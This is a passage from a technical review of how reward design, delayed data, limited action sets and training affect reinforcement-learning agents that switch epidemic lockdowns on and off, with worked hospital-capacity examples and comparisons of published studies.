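where $g$ is the reproduction number under the current restrictions and $\tau$ sets the time scale. If infections return to their starting level, $\ln I$ hasn't changed overall, so the average of $g$ must be 1 whatever route they took. And if the cost of restrictions is proportional to the reduction in $g$, every such route has the same average cost. Alternating between lockdown and opening is then exactly as expensive as holding infections steady.

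One repeating schedule for the hospital is 14 days of lockdown followed by 7 days open, which keeps demand between 50 and 100 beds. The delay makes this schedule look strange. The agent orders each lockdown at 58 beds, while demand is still falling, and reopens at 82. An official watching the occupancy figures could reasonably conclude that the agent had things backwards. (The trigger of 37 beds applies only when the town has been open for at least the previous ten days.)

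### The price of a middle stage

So far the town has only been able to open or lock down, so the agent has had to alternate. Add a middle stage that holds demand exactly flat. Let lockdown cost 1 a day, an open day nothing, and the middle stage $m$ a day. Alternating costs

$$\frac{2}{3}\times 1+\frac{1}{3}\times 0\approx 0.67$$

a day on average, so it beats the middle stage whenever $m$ is above 0.67. Over a 21-day cycle, alternating costs 14. Staying at the middle stage costs 10.5 if $m=0.5$ and 16.8 if $m=0.8$. The agent in the second town will open and close every few weeks, and the agent in the first won't, although both rewards have the same cut-off at 100 beds.

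The break-even cost is 0.67 because the middle stage achieves two thirds of lockdown's reduction in the growth rate, and at 0.67 its cost is proportional to its effect. If each further reduction costs more than the last (a convex cost), the middle stage costs less than 0.67 and the agent should hold steady. If the first reductions cost the most (a concave cost), it should alternate. PandemicSimulator's cost curve is convex in the stage number, but its stage 3 still costs 65% as much as stage 4. If a town with this hospital's growth rates needed stage 3 to hold demand flat, holding steady and alternating would cost nearly the same before any switching penalty.

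*Optimal Lockdown Policies driven by Socioeconomic Costs* (2021) derives a related result in a model with a fixed time horizon. If lockdown costs are concave or linear, the best policy switches only once, from total lockdown to none. If they are convex, a partial lockdown can be best for part of the time. *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic* (2022) proves that when the aim is to minimise total infections with a limited budget of restrictions, a single uninterrupted lockdown at the maximum permitted strength beats every alternative, including a series of lockdowns. Neither result involves a hospital limit.

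A limit alone isn't enough to cause swings either. *Optimal epidemic suppression under an ICU constraint* (Miclo, Spiro and Weibull, 2020) assumes that infections may never exceed intensive-care capacity and that illness below that limit carries no penalty. Restrictions in its model take effect at once, can be set at any strength, and have a cost proportional to that strength. The best policy lets infections rise to the limit, as in the 100-bed example, and imposes no restrictions before then. It then imposes a single sudden lockdown and eases it gradually, holding infections at the limit until enough people are immune for restrictions to end. Alternating between lockdown and reopening would leave beds empty part of the time and slow the build-up of immunity, which the example ignores.

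Whether real restrictions have convex costs is an open question. Gros and Gros assume proportional costs in their proof but accept that convexity is likely, since masks cost the economy little and reducing infections quickly takes much harsher measures. Convex costs would weaken the case for stop-and-go policies. But a restaurant at half capacity still pays its full rent, so some half-measures may cost nearly as much as closure. When designers of a simulated epidemic assign a cost to each stage, they also decide, perhaps without noticing, whether the agent should alternate.

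A reward can also penalize a lockdown according to its length. In Iannucci and colleagues' reward, the penalty for each day of full lockdown is 800 times the number of consecutive days it has lasted, multiplied by a weight. Before the weight is applied, 20 consecutive days add up to a penalty of 168,000, while two separate ten-day lockdowns add up to 88,000, plus the penalty for any restrictions in between. The formula reflects the growing burden of a long lockdown, as intended, but it also gives the agent a reason to interrupt a lockdown and start again. Iannucci and colleagues call their cost function illustrative and expect policy makers to replace it.

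### Telling four causes of swings apart

An agent's restrictions can switch on and off because the reward makes alternation the best policy, because its observations are late or noisy, because it can only choose between open and closed, or because it had too little training. These causes can produce similar plots of restrictions over time.

The reward is the easiest possible cause to check. A researcher can run the best steady policy available to the agent through the same simulated epidemics and score it with the training reward. If alternation scores higher, the reward favours it, at least with those actions, and reducing the penalty for the middle stage should stop the swings after the agent is retrained. If the steady policy scores higher but the agent still alternates, the cause is its observations or its training.

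Late observations matter because the same figure can call for opposite decisions. In the 21-day schedule above, occupancy passes 82 beds twice. On the way up the agent should stay locked down, and on the way down it should reopen. An agent that observes only today's occupancy can't tell these moments apart. Iannucci and colleagues' agent chooses restrictions from intensive-care occupancy alone, and they acknowledge that the usual proofs of convergence don't cover this. (They don't say that it caused swings.)

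van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, warn that moving too quickly between light and severe restrictions may cause wild oscillations in cases. They compared a control rule based on hospital figures 14 days old with one based on test results two days old, and the fresher figures led to fewer cases and lighter restrictions on average. In the 100-bed example, a total lag of 14 days would put the trigger at 25 beds, and a lag of two days would put it at 82.

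The direct test is to give the agent the true current state and its own recent decisions, and see whether the swings shrink. Beregi and Parag ran a similar test with their planning program. With perfect data and weekly reviews, infections still fluctuated around the target. A reporting delay averaging seven days made the peaks higher and the fluctuations larger, as did reviewing restrictions every fortnight instead of every week. When only 30% of infections were reported, infections fluctuated around a higher level. Worse data hardly changed the share of days spent under each restriction, so the program was mistiming its restrictions. With a realistic delay and under-reporting together, infections overshot the target about fivefold with weekly reviews and tenfold with fortnightly ones.

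The fluctuations that remained under perfect data are probably due largely to the available actions. Beregi and Parag offer three levels of restriction, which in their COVID-19 simulations give reproduction numbers of 3.5, 1.75 and 0.7. None of them holds infections steady, so the program has to keep switching between levels that let the epidemic grow and one that shrinks it. Arango and Pelov's agent has only "open" and "lockdown", and any good policy with those two actions would produce the same short cycles around the bed limit. Adding a level that brings the reproduction number close to 1, with a penalty small enough for the agent to use it, and retraining would test this explanation. If the agent settles on the new level, the lack of such a level caused the fluctuations.

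Incomplete training is visible in the learning process. Iannucci and colleagues first tried an agent that updated its value estimates once per ten-day decision, which gave it 30 updates for a table of 800 entries. It reacted late and weakly, and intensive-care use exceeded England's recorded peak. Their final version practised on 80,000 simulated episodes before each decision. They treated training as complete when the estimates had almost stopped changing and fewer than 1% of the chosen actions differed from those of the previous episode. Training several agents from different random starts is another useful check, because swings caused by unfinished learning should vary between agents and fade with more practice.

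Poor training results can come from the reward itself. Arango and Pelov's first reward penalised excess bed use but not lockdown, and it sometimes produced a good policy and sometimes a very poor one. They suspected that the agent's value estimates for opening and for locking down were too close together. The reward formula may explain why, since every policy that stays under the bed limit gets a perfect score of zero, even one that locks down early and never reopens. More training wouldn't have helped the agent choose between these policies.

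## Switching policies in published experiments

Several published agents switch restrictions on and off, and the differences between their designs help to show whether the switching comes from the reward, the observations, the available actions or the training. The teams mostly report average cycle lengths or the number of days at each restriction level, and rarely say how often restrictions changed.

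### Only open or closed

Arango and Pelov simulated a region of 20 million people that has just come out of a 60-day lockdown. Each day their agent observes the number of current infections and chooses to open or lock down. The reproduction number is 0.7 under lockdown and 1.7, 1.5, 1.3 or 1.1 when the region is open, depending on the experiment. The reward penalises lockdown days and intensive-care use above a limit of 1,400 beds, which is 70% of the region's capacity. They compared the agent with a fixed rule that locks the region down when occupancy is above 1,400 beds and reopens it when occupancy is below that limit.

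| Reproduction number when open | Agent: days open / locked down | Fixed rule: days open / locked down | Fixed rule: peak beds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 3 / 6 | 28 / 48 | 3,520 |
| 1.5 | 4 / 6 | 34 / 42 | 2,848 |
| 1.3 | 5 / 4 | 43 / 33 | 2,100 |
| 1.1 | 11 / 3 | 82 / 19 | no large overshoot |

When the agent set the policy, occupancy stayed close to the limit, with little or no overshoot. There were 12,810 simulated deaths over 270 days at a reproduction number of 1.7, compared with 19,553 under the fixed rule. The difference is partly because the simulator raises the death rate in hospital once intensive care is over capacity.

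The agent achieved this by changing restrictions seven or eight times as often as the fixed rule, not by locking down less. Its share of each cycle in lockdown was slightly higher than the rule's in every row (67% versus 63% in the top row).

With only these two actions, the agent has to alternate to stay near the limit, so the experiment can't show whether the reward favours alternation. The comparison with the fixed rule doesn't isolate the benefit of learning either, because the agent responds to infections while the rule is triggered by intensive-care occupancy. Infections respond to a lockdown sooner than occupancy, which in this simulator takes at least 11 days to start falling. A fixed rule triggered by infections would be a fairer baseline and would probably cycle faster too.

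Arango and Pelov also tuned the weight on excess bed use by hand for each reproduction number, so differences between the rows could come partly from differences in the reward.

### Switching without a hospital limit in the reward

Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020), in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*, applied their weighted sum of lockdown days, infections and deaths to a simulation of India's 640 districts. The simulation does not include hospital capacity. Each week the agent opens or locks down each district. In an average district of about two million people, preventing one infection offsets roughly two and a half weeks of lockdown in the final score. The agent also receives a weekly reward, whose formula as printed gives lockdown even less weight because it divides the lockdown penalty by the district's population.

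The agent locked down many districts early, released them slowly, and imposed sporadic local lockdowns for the rest of the year. Khadilkar and colleagues attribute the later lockdowns to small outbreaks, since the agent observes how fast cases have grown in the last few days as well as how many there are. If they are right, the switching is a sensible response to new information.

Chance may also contribute to the sporadic lockdowns. The agent doesn't always take the action with the higher estimated value. Under the formula the team used, if the two estimates differ by 0.1, it takes the worse action about 38% of the time. A week of lockdown lowers a district's final score by only about 0.02, so the choice could be nearly random when little is at stake. Rerunning the trained agent without this randomness would show how many of the sporadic lockdowns remain.

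The clearest threshold fluctuation in this study came from a fixed rule that locked down a district whenever more than four people per million had symptoms and otherwise kept it open. All year, the number of districts in lockdown moved between 180 and 315, and infections stayed near 9,000 nationally. A modified rule that kept districts closed until cases fell below 0.4 per million made the changes smoother, but infections returned whenever districts reopened. In this simulation, people can pass on the virus before they have symptoms, and a few people still move around during lockdowns, so cases fall slowly and come back quickly.

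The team then gave the agent a third option, a 90% lockdown. About 250 districts needed the full lockdown at some point, down from 380. Districts mostly moved between neighbouring levels, though intermittent lockdowns continued. This is a weak test of whether a middle level ends switching, because a 90% lockdown is nearly a full one.

A set of three actions can also lack one that holds infections roughly level. Ohi, Mridha and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring optimal control of epidemic spread using reinforcement learning*, trained an agent in a virtual pandemic modelled on COVID-19, with movement cuts of 0%, 25% or 75%. If transmission falls in proportion to movement, a 25% cut stops growth only when the reproduction number starts below about 1.3, while a 75% cut shrinks the epidemic whenever that number starts below 4. Between those values, the agent could hold infections roughly level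 only by alternating between the 75% cut and a weaker one. The reward has no cut-off at a hospital limit, so any cycling by this agent must have another cause.

Gemignani, d'Onofrio and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time responses to epidemics*, do report rapid switching, again without a capacity term. Their model represents Italy. Each week for a year, the agent observes the exact state of the epidemic and isolates 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the population. The reward is

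$$r_t=-\Lambda\,c^{\text{indirect}}_t-(1-\Lambda)\,c^{\text{direct}}_t$$

where the indirect cost is economic output lost to isolation and illness, and the direct cost is hospital care plus the working years lost to deaths. The weight $\Lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value gives the economy more priority.

With $\Lambda=0.05$, the agent kept the strictest level for long periods, broken by short reopenings, and almost nobody died. With $\Lambda=0.2$, it waited 15 weeks, imposed a strong lockdown for about six weeks, and then switched fairly regularly between the 25% and 50% levels. At 0.3, the pattern became more fragmented and included periods with no restrictions. At 0.4, hospitals briefly exceeded capacity, and the agent then stayed mostly at the 25% level. Higher values led to large epidemics.

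The regular switching at $\Lambda=0.2$ is the most informative case because we can rule out several explanations. The agent has perfect data, so imperfect data can't explain the switching. Patients who can't get a hospital bed die at four times the usual rate, which gives the agent an indirect incentive to keep hospital demand within capacity, but demand stayed well below capacity in this run.

The cost of isolation doesn't favour alternation either. Lost output is proportional to the share of people isolated, but the three isolation levels cut transmission by 32%, 58% and 77%, so each step adds less than the one before. The cost of reducing transmission is therefore convex, and the agent should hold isolation steady if it has a suitable level. The model's parameters imply a basic reproduction number of about 1.95, which the 25% level reduces to 1.33 and the 50% level to 0.82. Holding infections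 steady early in the epidemic would take a level of about 40%, which the agent doesn't have. Without it, one would expect the agent to switch between 25% and 50%, though nobody has added the level and retrained the agent.

Training could still contribute to the switching. Gemignani and colleagues trained ten agents for each value of $\Lambda$ and found that policies could differ substantially between random starts, most visibly at $\Lambda=0.6$. They analysed the best-scoring network for each value.

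Earlier work on the same model computed the best restrictions for the whole year in advance and allowed any strength. With a low $\Lambda$, the best plan was to lock down early and hard for a long time, then lift all restrictions. The learning agent instead reopened repeatedly at $\Lambda=0.05$, probably because of its coarser actions or imperfect training. Repeating the earlier calculation with four restriction levels and weekly decisions would distinguish between these two explanations.

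### What happens when deaths join a capacity term

None of these studies changes only the threshold term, for example by moving the limit or replacing a fixed penalty with a growing one. *Disease control as an optimization problem* varies the actions under a critical-care limit, allowing restrictions of any strength in some calculations and only discrete levels in others. It uses optimisation methods to find the fewest restrictions that never breach the limit, so it doesn't test a penalty in a reward.

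*Deep reinforcement learning framework for controlling infectious disease outbreaks* (Khatami and Gopalappa, 2022), a preprint, comes closest to a controlled change of reward. Its agent chooses among contact reductions of 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% over 400 days. With a normal day's economic output set to 1, the reward falls by 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 for each day at the three restricted levels, and by 1 for any day on which hospital demand reaches capacity, however large the excess. The team trained agents on this reward, and then on a version that keeps the capacity penalty and also subtracts 0.1 for each death.

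With only the capacity term and no travel from elsewhere, the best policy used the 50% level for 62 days and the 25% level for 46 days, and ended restrictions on day 209. Hospital demand never exceeded capacity, but about 79% of the population caught the virus. When deaths counted too, the best policy started restrictions once 0.01% of the population had been infected and kept some in place until the end of the simulation, and nobody died.

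Both versions had the same limit, so the difference comes from the penalty on deaths. Of these studies, this one most directly tests what a capacity term leaves out.

It offers much less on switching, because Khatami and Gopalappa report the number of days at each level but not their order. An average of 40 days at 25% and 40 at 50% would look the same in their bar charts whether the agent switched once or every day. Under the capacity term, the 108 days of restrictions probably left little room for reopening. If the agent began on day 95, the latest start that didn't worsen the outcome, only about six days between then and day 209 were unrestricted. The agent could still have moved back and forth between 25% and 50%. Its costs are proportional to the reduction in contacts, so apart from the effects of immunity and the hospital limit, the reward gives little advantage to a steady level.

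### Control from late and incomplete data

Beregi and Parag examined the effect of poor data far more thoroughly than the other teams. Their planning program needs no training, so unfinished learning can't cause its swings. For COVID-19, the full reward for each day is

$$r_t=-0.00026\,|I_t-5000|-\phi_t-5\,b_t$$

where $I_t$ is the number of new infections and $\phi_t$ is the restriction cost, which is 0.15 for a full lockdown but only 0.01 for limited distancing. The last term adds a penalty for large overshoots: $b_t$ is 1 when infections exceed 7,500, which is 1.5 times the target, and 0 otherwise.

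The penalty jumps sharply at 7,500 infections. A day just above that level carries a penalty of about 5.65, not counting restrictions, which is as much as 38 days of lockdown. A day with no infections carries a penalty of only 1.3. The program therefore has a strong incentive to lock down before infections reach 7,500, and a weaker incentive to loosen restrictions when infections are far below the target.

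Weekly reviews make it hard to keep infections steady near the target. Once distancing has taken full effect, infections grow by roughly half in four or five days. If the program chooses distancing when infections are at the target, they can pass 7,500 before the next review, while lockdown makes them fall below the target. The reward, the review interval and the three available levels all contribute to this problem. Beregi and Parag tested only one reward, so they can't tell how much of the fluctuation comes from the extra penalty. Repeating the runs with perfect data, after removing the penalty or moving its threshold to 10,000, would show how much it contributes.

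Beregi and Parag cite research suggesting that strict measures cost five or six times as much as limited ones, but they set the ratio at 15 in their reward to make the two levels more distinct. They used an automated search to find a weight on distance from the target that performed well with perfect data, so this weight isn't an estimate of the harm from an infection.

They compared the program with two simpler strategies. Under a threshold rule, lockdown began when reported cases reached 2,500 a day and ended when they fell to 1,500. A fixed schedule alternated 45 days of lockdown with 9 days without restrictions. They ran 1,000 simulated epidemics for each setting, with average reporting delays from 3.5 to 21 days.

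The program's restrictions cost less than those of either alternative. But as delays grew, both the program and the threshold rule allowed much higher peaks and wider swings in infections. In some runs infections exceeded the target a hundredfold. Once the average delay reached 10.5 to 14 days, depending on how much it varied, the fixed schedule could control infections better than the program. The schedule uses no data, so it avoids the mistimed decisions that come from reacting to old data. But its designer has to know in advance how fast the disease spreads and how well restrictions work, and a schedule built on wrong values may fail to control the epidemic.

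Delays did more damage overall than under-reporting. For the same average delay, widely varying delays did less damage, because some reports arrived early enough to be useful. Variation made under-reporting more harmful. If laboratories always find 30% of infections, the reported curve is too low but has the right shape, whereas if the share varies from day to day, a random drop can look like a shrinking epidemic and the program may loosen restrictions too soon.

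The same experiments on Ebola indicate that the damage from a delay depends on how much the epidemic can grow in the meantime. An infected person passes on Ebola after about 15 days on average, against 6.5 for COVID-19, so the epidemic changes more slowly while officials wait for data. With realistic delays and under-reporting, Ebola infections overshot the target about threefold with weekly reviews and fourfold with fortnightly ones, compared with fivefold and tenfold for COVID-19. An almost constant delay of 21 days produced COVID-19 peaks of 100 to 1,000 times the target, but Ebola peaks of only four or five times the target.

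Beregi and Parag don't report whether poor data made the program switch more often. They measured peaks, the range of infections after the epidemic stabilised, and the share of days under each restriction. The number of switches can't be worked out from the share of days, because two runs can have the same share of lockdown days with a few long lockdowns in one and many short ones in the other.

When the team raised the basic reproduction number from 3.5 to 4.5 on day 130 to imitate a new variant, the program re-estimated transmission from recent cases and kept infections around the target. It also controlled the epidemic when the effect of each restriction varied at random, though peaks were sometimes larger.

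Two simplifications affect how far these numbers apply. The program treats reported cases as current and complete, whereas real analysts often correct for known delays. The swings are therefore probably larger than a well-equipped health agency would see. The simulations also leave out immunity, so the epidemic never runs out of susceptible people and the need for restrictions never ends.

### Whether cycling is a good compromise

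Arango and Pelov present short cycles as a benefit, arguing that most businesses can adapt to a closure of a few days, while a long lockdown does severe economic damage, especially where the government can't afford to support people. They recommend cycles only as a temporary measure for such regions, to give them time to improve testing, contact tracing and hospital staffing. Wu and colleagues also list short lockdown cycles among the solutions researchers have suggested.

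Arango and Pelov propose averaging the lengths of the agent's open and closed periods, announcing a regular schedule, and updating it after several cycles. Officials then wouldn't have to follow the agent's decisions day by day. People could plan ahead, which partly answers the objection to constant change.

The case against is that the reward makes reversals free. In Arango and Pelov's simulator, transmission changes the moment the agent changes its decision, and businesses lose nothing by closing and reopening. A nine-day cycle also drifts through the calendar. A restaurant that opens for three days in every nine would be open on a weekend in some cycles and not in others, and a school would have to rewrite its timetable each time. (One proposal that Arango and Pelov cite, with four days open and ten closed, at least repeats every two weeks.)

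Compliance is a further problem. Gemignani and colleagues say the rapid switching in their results depends on idealised assumptions about behaviour, including a public that never tires of restrictions. They left out a switching cost to compare their results with the earlier calculations, and want future versions to include one, along with changing behaviour. Beregi and Parag allow changes only weekly or fortnightly, partly because they expect faster changes to strain logistics and compliance. More frequent reviews would improve control in their model, but they think the public's response would probably make the restrictions less effective.

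Even a modest cost per reversal would matter. Suppose each opening or closing does as much economic harm as one extra day of lockdown. Arango and Pelov's nine-day cycle has six days of lockdown and two reversals, so it would cost as much as eight days of lockdown. The fixed rule's 76-day cycle also has two reversals, which would raise its cost only from 48 days to 50. The agent's cycles might well be worth the disruption, since it would still have prevented about 6,700 more deaths than the fixed rule. Officials would need to know the cost of a reversal to decide, and none of these teams measured it.

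## Penalties and rules that limit switching

A designer who wants fewer reversals can penalize the agent for each one, or restrict when and how it may switch. Either method can make the agent slow to respond to a real surge.

### Charging for each change

Take again the town with 100 hospital beds, where demand doubles in 7 open days and halves in 14 days of lockdown. If the middle stage costs 0.8 a day, alternating between lockdown and opening, at 0.67 a day, saves 0.13 a day. Now add a switching penalty of 1. Each full cycle has two changes and costs an extra 2, which takes 15 days of savings to recover. For a penalty of $c$ and a middle stage that costs $m$ a day, alternation pays only if the cycle is longer than

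$$T^{*}=\frac{2c}{m-\tfrac{2}{3}}$$

days. The 21-day cycle survives this penalty, since it now costs 16 and three weeks at the middle stage cost 16.8. A 42-day cycle does better still, at 30 against 33.6, because the same two charges cover twice as many days. The penalty therefore makes the agent switch less often, but it also favours wider swings. Demand moves between 50 and 100 beds in the 21-day cycle and between 25 and 100 in the 42-day one.

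The penalty would have to exceed 8 per change to make even a single 120-day cycle unprofitable. If the middle stage reduced the reward by 0.7 a day, a penalty just above 2 would be enough. If the agent can choose only between open and closed, the switching will stop only if the penalty is so large that staying locked down or letting the hospital overflow yields a higher total reward.

The form of the penalty also affects whether the agent changes restrictions gradually or all at once. Suppose there are five stages, the first with no restrictions, and the agent must move from the first to the strictest. If every change carries the same fixed penalty, one big jump incurs a quarter of the penalty of four single-stage steps. If the penalty is proportional to the number of stages moved, the two are equal. If it is proportional to the square of that number, the jump incurs four times the penalty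 of the steps. A fixed penalty is therefore a poor choice for a designer who wants gradual reopening.

### When the penalty is too large

An agent loses more reward from a false alarm when the switching penalty is large. Suppose demand in the open town has reached 37 beds, the last point at which a lockdown can prevent a breach, and the agent can't tell whether a wave is starting or the rise will pass within a week.

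If the agent waits a week and the wave is real, demand peaks at 200 beds, and the penalty that grows with the excess adds up to about 9.3. If it locks down for a week and the figure was a blip, it has wasted 7 on lockdown and $2c$ on two changes. (If the wave is real, it has to pay for a lockdown and two changes whether or not it waits.) With $p$ as the probability that the wave is real, the agent should lock down immediately only if

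$$p>\frac{7+2c}{16.3+2c}$$

With no switching penalty, that means a probability of at least 43%. The threshold rises to 49% with a penalty of 1 and to 71% with a penalty of 8, the amount needed to end cycling over 120 days. An agent trained with the largest penalty would fail to act on many more early warnings. It would also be slower to reopen, because the penalty applies to that change as well.

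### How much evidence there is

There is very little clean evidence that switching penalties work. Of the thirteen studies in Bolshov and Chumachenko's review, only two, by Guo and colleagues and by Kompella and colleagues, penalize switching, and the review's table of results lists no comparison with an agent trained without the penalty. PandemicSimulator's agent oscillated briefly between its two strictest stages despite the penalty. *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes large changes only when the agent can choose restrictions of any strength, partly to help training converge.

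*A Deep Q-learning/genetic Algorithms Based Novel Methodology* (2020) comes closest to a before-and-after test. Its agent chooses among four levels of restriction each day for 200 days, in a simulated country of 126 million people. The agent earns 10 for a day without restrictions and 8, 6 or 4 for a day under the three progressively stricter levels. If patients outnumber beds that day, it receives −1,000 instead.

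In the first two experiments, the reward contained no penalty for switching. The best sequences jumped mostly between total isolation and no restrictions, sometimes from one day to the next. The agent had little reason to do anything else, because each restricted level lowered the reward in proportion to its cut in contacts. The three levels cut contacts by 25%, 50% and 75% and lowered the reward by 2, 4 and 6 a day, so alternating lowered it about as much as holding steady. Even a small switching penalty might have changed this behaviour.

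The third experiment added a much stronger rule, which required the agent to start at its strictest level and then only loosen restrictions, except for one return to total isolation at the end. If the agent broke this pattern, that day and every remaining day earned −10. The best sequence had very few changes because the pattern allows no more than four. The agent kept infections very low until it lifted restrictions, and then let infections rise.

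The average score in the third experiment was 1,568, compared with 1,658 in the first and 1,831 in the second. But these differences can't be attributed to the pattern rule alone. The number of beds fell by two thirds during the second and third experiments but stayed constant in the first. The second experiment also assumed that warmer weather would gradually halve transmission, and the agent in the third trained for twice as long. Rerunning the third experiment without the pattern rule would have isolated the rule's effect.

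A limit on switching can also badly restrict the response to a surge. Under this rule, an agent that has fully reopened can tighten only once more, and then it has to stay in total isolation until the simulation ends.

### Fewer chances to change

A longer decision interval limits switching without changing the reward function. The intervals in Bolshov and Chumachenko's review range from a day to a week. For example, Guo and colleagues' agent acts every three days, and Zhang and colleagues' acts every five. Kompella and colleagues tried three-day and weekly decisions to reduce their agent's oscillations, and found that weekly decisions lowered the reward only slightly.

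In the 100-bed town, weekly decisions wouldn't prevent the 21-day cycle, because 14 days of lockdown and 7 days open are both whole numbers of weeks. Fortnightly decisions would prevent it, and the shortest balanced cycle would then be 28 days closed and 14 open, with demand swinging between 25 and 100 beds.

Longer intervals between reviews also force the agent to act earlier. If demand is growing and the agent doesn't lock down at one weekly review, demand will double by the next and keep growing through the ten-day delay. To avoid a breach, the agent must lock down if more than 19 beds are in use at a review, instead of 37. With fortnightly reviews, the threshold is 9. An agent that keeps its old threshold will overshoot, and Beregi and Parag's planning program overshot further when it reviewed restrictions less often.

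A cap on the number of changes is stricter. *Optimal intervention strategies to mitigate the COVID-19 pandemic effects* (2021), which plans restrictions in advance and doesn't train an agent, writes it as

$$|\mathcal{R}(u)|\le \hat n_1,\qquad |\mathcal{T}|\le \hat n_2$$

where $\mathcal{R}(u)$ is the set of different restriction levels that plan $u$ uses and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of times at which it changes level. The limits $\hat n_1$ and $\hat n_2$ are fixed numbers, justified by practicality and by the public fatigue that frequent changes cause. Nobody has to put a price on a change, which is an advantage, because nobody knows the right price. But a government that has used up its changes can't respond to a new variant without breaking the cap.

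Other rules limit the size of each change. *What If…?*, for example, lets the agent move only one step a week. This prevents sudden lockdowns and reopenings, though the agent could still tighten one week and loosen the next. It also slows the response to an emergency. An agent that starts at the loosest of four levels can't reach the strictest until its third decision, two weeks after it began to tighten.

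### Separate cut-offs and waiting times

Simple trigger rules often use one threshold for both closing and reopening. If the count is noisy, the rule can flip from day to day as the count crosses the threshold and comes back. Using two thresholds, one for tightening and a lower one for relaxing, prevents this because the count has to move all the way from one to the other before the rule switches again.

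Using separate cut-offs for locking down and reopening also slows the larger cycle. Suppose the hospital town locks down when demand rises to 37 beds and reopens when it falls back to 37. Because of the ten-day delay, demand keeps rising to 100 after each lockdown begins and keeps falling to about 23 after each reopening. A full cycle takes 45 days. If the town instead reopens at half the old level, about 19 beds, demand has to halve once more and double once more in each cycle. That adds 14 days of lockdown and 7 open days, so the cycle takes 66 days and the town changes its restrictions about 11 times a year instead of 16. The town spends two thirds of its days in lockdown in both cases. Khadilkar and colleagues' rule with a lower reopening level behaved much like this.

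A minimum waiting time before reopening has nearly the same effect as the lower cut-off. If the town reopens only after 14 days below 37 beds, demand will have halved again by then. A waiting time is easier to announce, and it doesn't require officials to rely on a small bed count.

*Infection dynamics of COVID-19 virus under lockdown and reopening* (Svoboda, Tkadlec and colleagues, 2022) studies a rule of this kind, with three settings, rather than a trained agent. The population locks down when the number of critically ill people exceeds a threshold $\tau$. During lockdown, each person has $k$ contacts a day instead of the usual 15. The lockdown ends once the number of critically ill people has stayed at or below $\tau$ for $d$ consecutive days. The waiting time applies only to reopening, so the rule can still impose a lockdown immediately.

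The simulated community has 20,000 people and 56 hospital beds. Each contact with an infectious person carries a 2% risk, about a tenth of infected people become critically ill, and survivors are immune for good. Without immunity, infections hold steady at about 5.3 contacts a day. With a waiting time of 10 days, the typical outcomes were:

| Lockdown begins above | 1.25 contacts a day | 6 contacts a day |
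|---|---|---|
| 3 critical cases | The disease usually dies out after one lockdown | The first peak stays within capacity, and later peaks are much smaller |
| 12 critical cases | Several peaks of similar size follow one another | The first peak slightly exceeds capacity |

The later peaks shrink under the milder lockdown because many people catch the virus during the first peak and become immune. A severe lockdown leaves almost everyone susceptible, so each reopening can cause another outbreak.

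Svoboda and colleagues then varied the severity of the lockdown and compared waiting times of 7 and 70 days. The best rule overall locked down early and hard and waited a long time to reopen. Keeping the peak low required a low threshold and a lockdown strict enough to shrink the epidemic. An even stricter lockdown hardly lowered the peak further, since most people who are critically ill at the peak were already infected when the lockdown began. The waiting time also had little effect on the peak, but it was the most important setting for reducing the total number of critical cases and the total time in lockdown, because reopening too early leads to another lockdown.

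There were two exceptions, both concerning time in lockdown. Very weak lockdowns took up fewer days, but only because the disease spread quickly through the population. When the wait was short and the lockdown mild, a lower threshold led to more days in lockdown.

Long waits before reopening work best in this model when they eradicate the disease, but neighbouring countries can reintroduce it. When a country with severe lockdowns bordered one with mild, long ones, infections kept crossing the border and causing new spikes, even if only one contact in 10,000 was with someone from the other country. Svoboda and colleagues didn't include economic costs or report how often the rule switched. Their results support waiting longer before reopening to reduce the total time in lockdown, at least in a closed population with lasting immunity.

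### A cost that grows with the length of a lockdown

The last remedy can encourage the switching it might be expected to prevent. Iannucci and colleagues built a decision system for England that observes the number of intensive-care beds occupied by COVID-19 patients, $y_t$, and chooses among no intervention, mild closures, a semi-lockdown and a full lockdown. The reward is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-P & \text{if } y_t>T_{\text{crash}}\\[2pt] -\kappa_{\text{icu}}\,y_t-\kappa_{\text{so-ec}}\,C(a_t,\ell_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

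where $a_t$ is the restriction level from 1 to 4, and the cost of restrictions is

$$C(a_t,\ell_t)=\begin{cases}0 & a_t=1\\ 50\log(1+\ell_t) & a_t=2\\ 200\,\ell_t & a_t=3\\ 800\,\ell_t & a_t=4\end{cases}$$

The counter $\ell_t$ is the number of consecutive days, including today, that restrictions have been at today's level or stricter. The paper's definition of the reward uses an emergency penalty of $P=10^5$ and a crash level of 6,000 beds, but its description of the experiments gives a penalty of $10^6$ and a crash level of 5,000. The weight on each occupied bed is 1, and the weight on restrictions is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

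These weights make the penalty for a long lockdown grow quickly. At a weight of 0.8, the eighth consecutive day of full lockdown carries a penalty of 5,120, more than the penalty for 5,000 occupied beds. At a weight of 0.2, the penalty takes 32 days to reach the same level.

Iannucci and colleagues compared two controllers over 300 simulated days starting in August 2020. Every ten days, the system re-estimates how fast the virus spreads under each level of restriction, and each controller plans 100 days ahead. The first controller is a threshold rule that separates the four restriction levels with three cut-offs, chosen by searching for the best expected reward. The second uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each restriction level at each band of bed occupancy.

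The team chose ten-day blocks because the government had changed its policy 20 times, and 30 blocks allow a similar number of changes. In the algorithms as written, though, this limit applies only to the Q-learning agent. The threshold rule updates its cut-offs every ten days but applies them to each day's occupancy, so its restrictions could change daily.

With the lowest weight on restrictions, both controllers had fewer patients in intensive care and better total rewards than the government's actual policy, and their scores were nearly equal. At the two higher weights, both avoided strict measures and had more patients in intensive care, and Q-learning scored better than the threshold rule. Its results also varied less over ten runs, perhaps because the threshold rule searched only near its previous cut-offs after the first block and so depended on where it started. Iannucci and colleagues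 attribute the gains over the government to tightening slightly earlier and relaxing strict measures somewhat earlier. They present the results as curves, with few numbers, and acknowledge that their controllers had the advantage of being trained on the same reward used to evaluate them.

As noted earlier, interrupting a full lockdown resets its cost under this formula. Even a break in semi-lockdown is enough, because the counter for full lockdown then restarts at 1. The counter for semi-lockdown doesn't restart, because full lockdown counts as "stricter". Here are three ways to arrange three ten-day blocks, with costs before weighting:

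| First block | Second block | Third block | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Semi | 219,000 |
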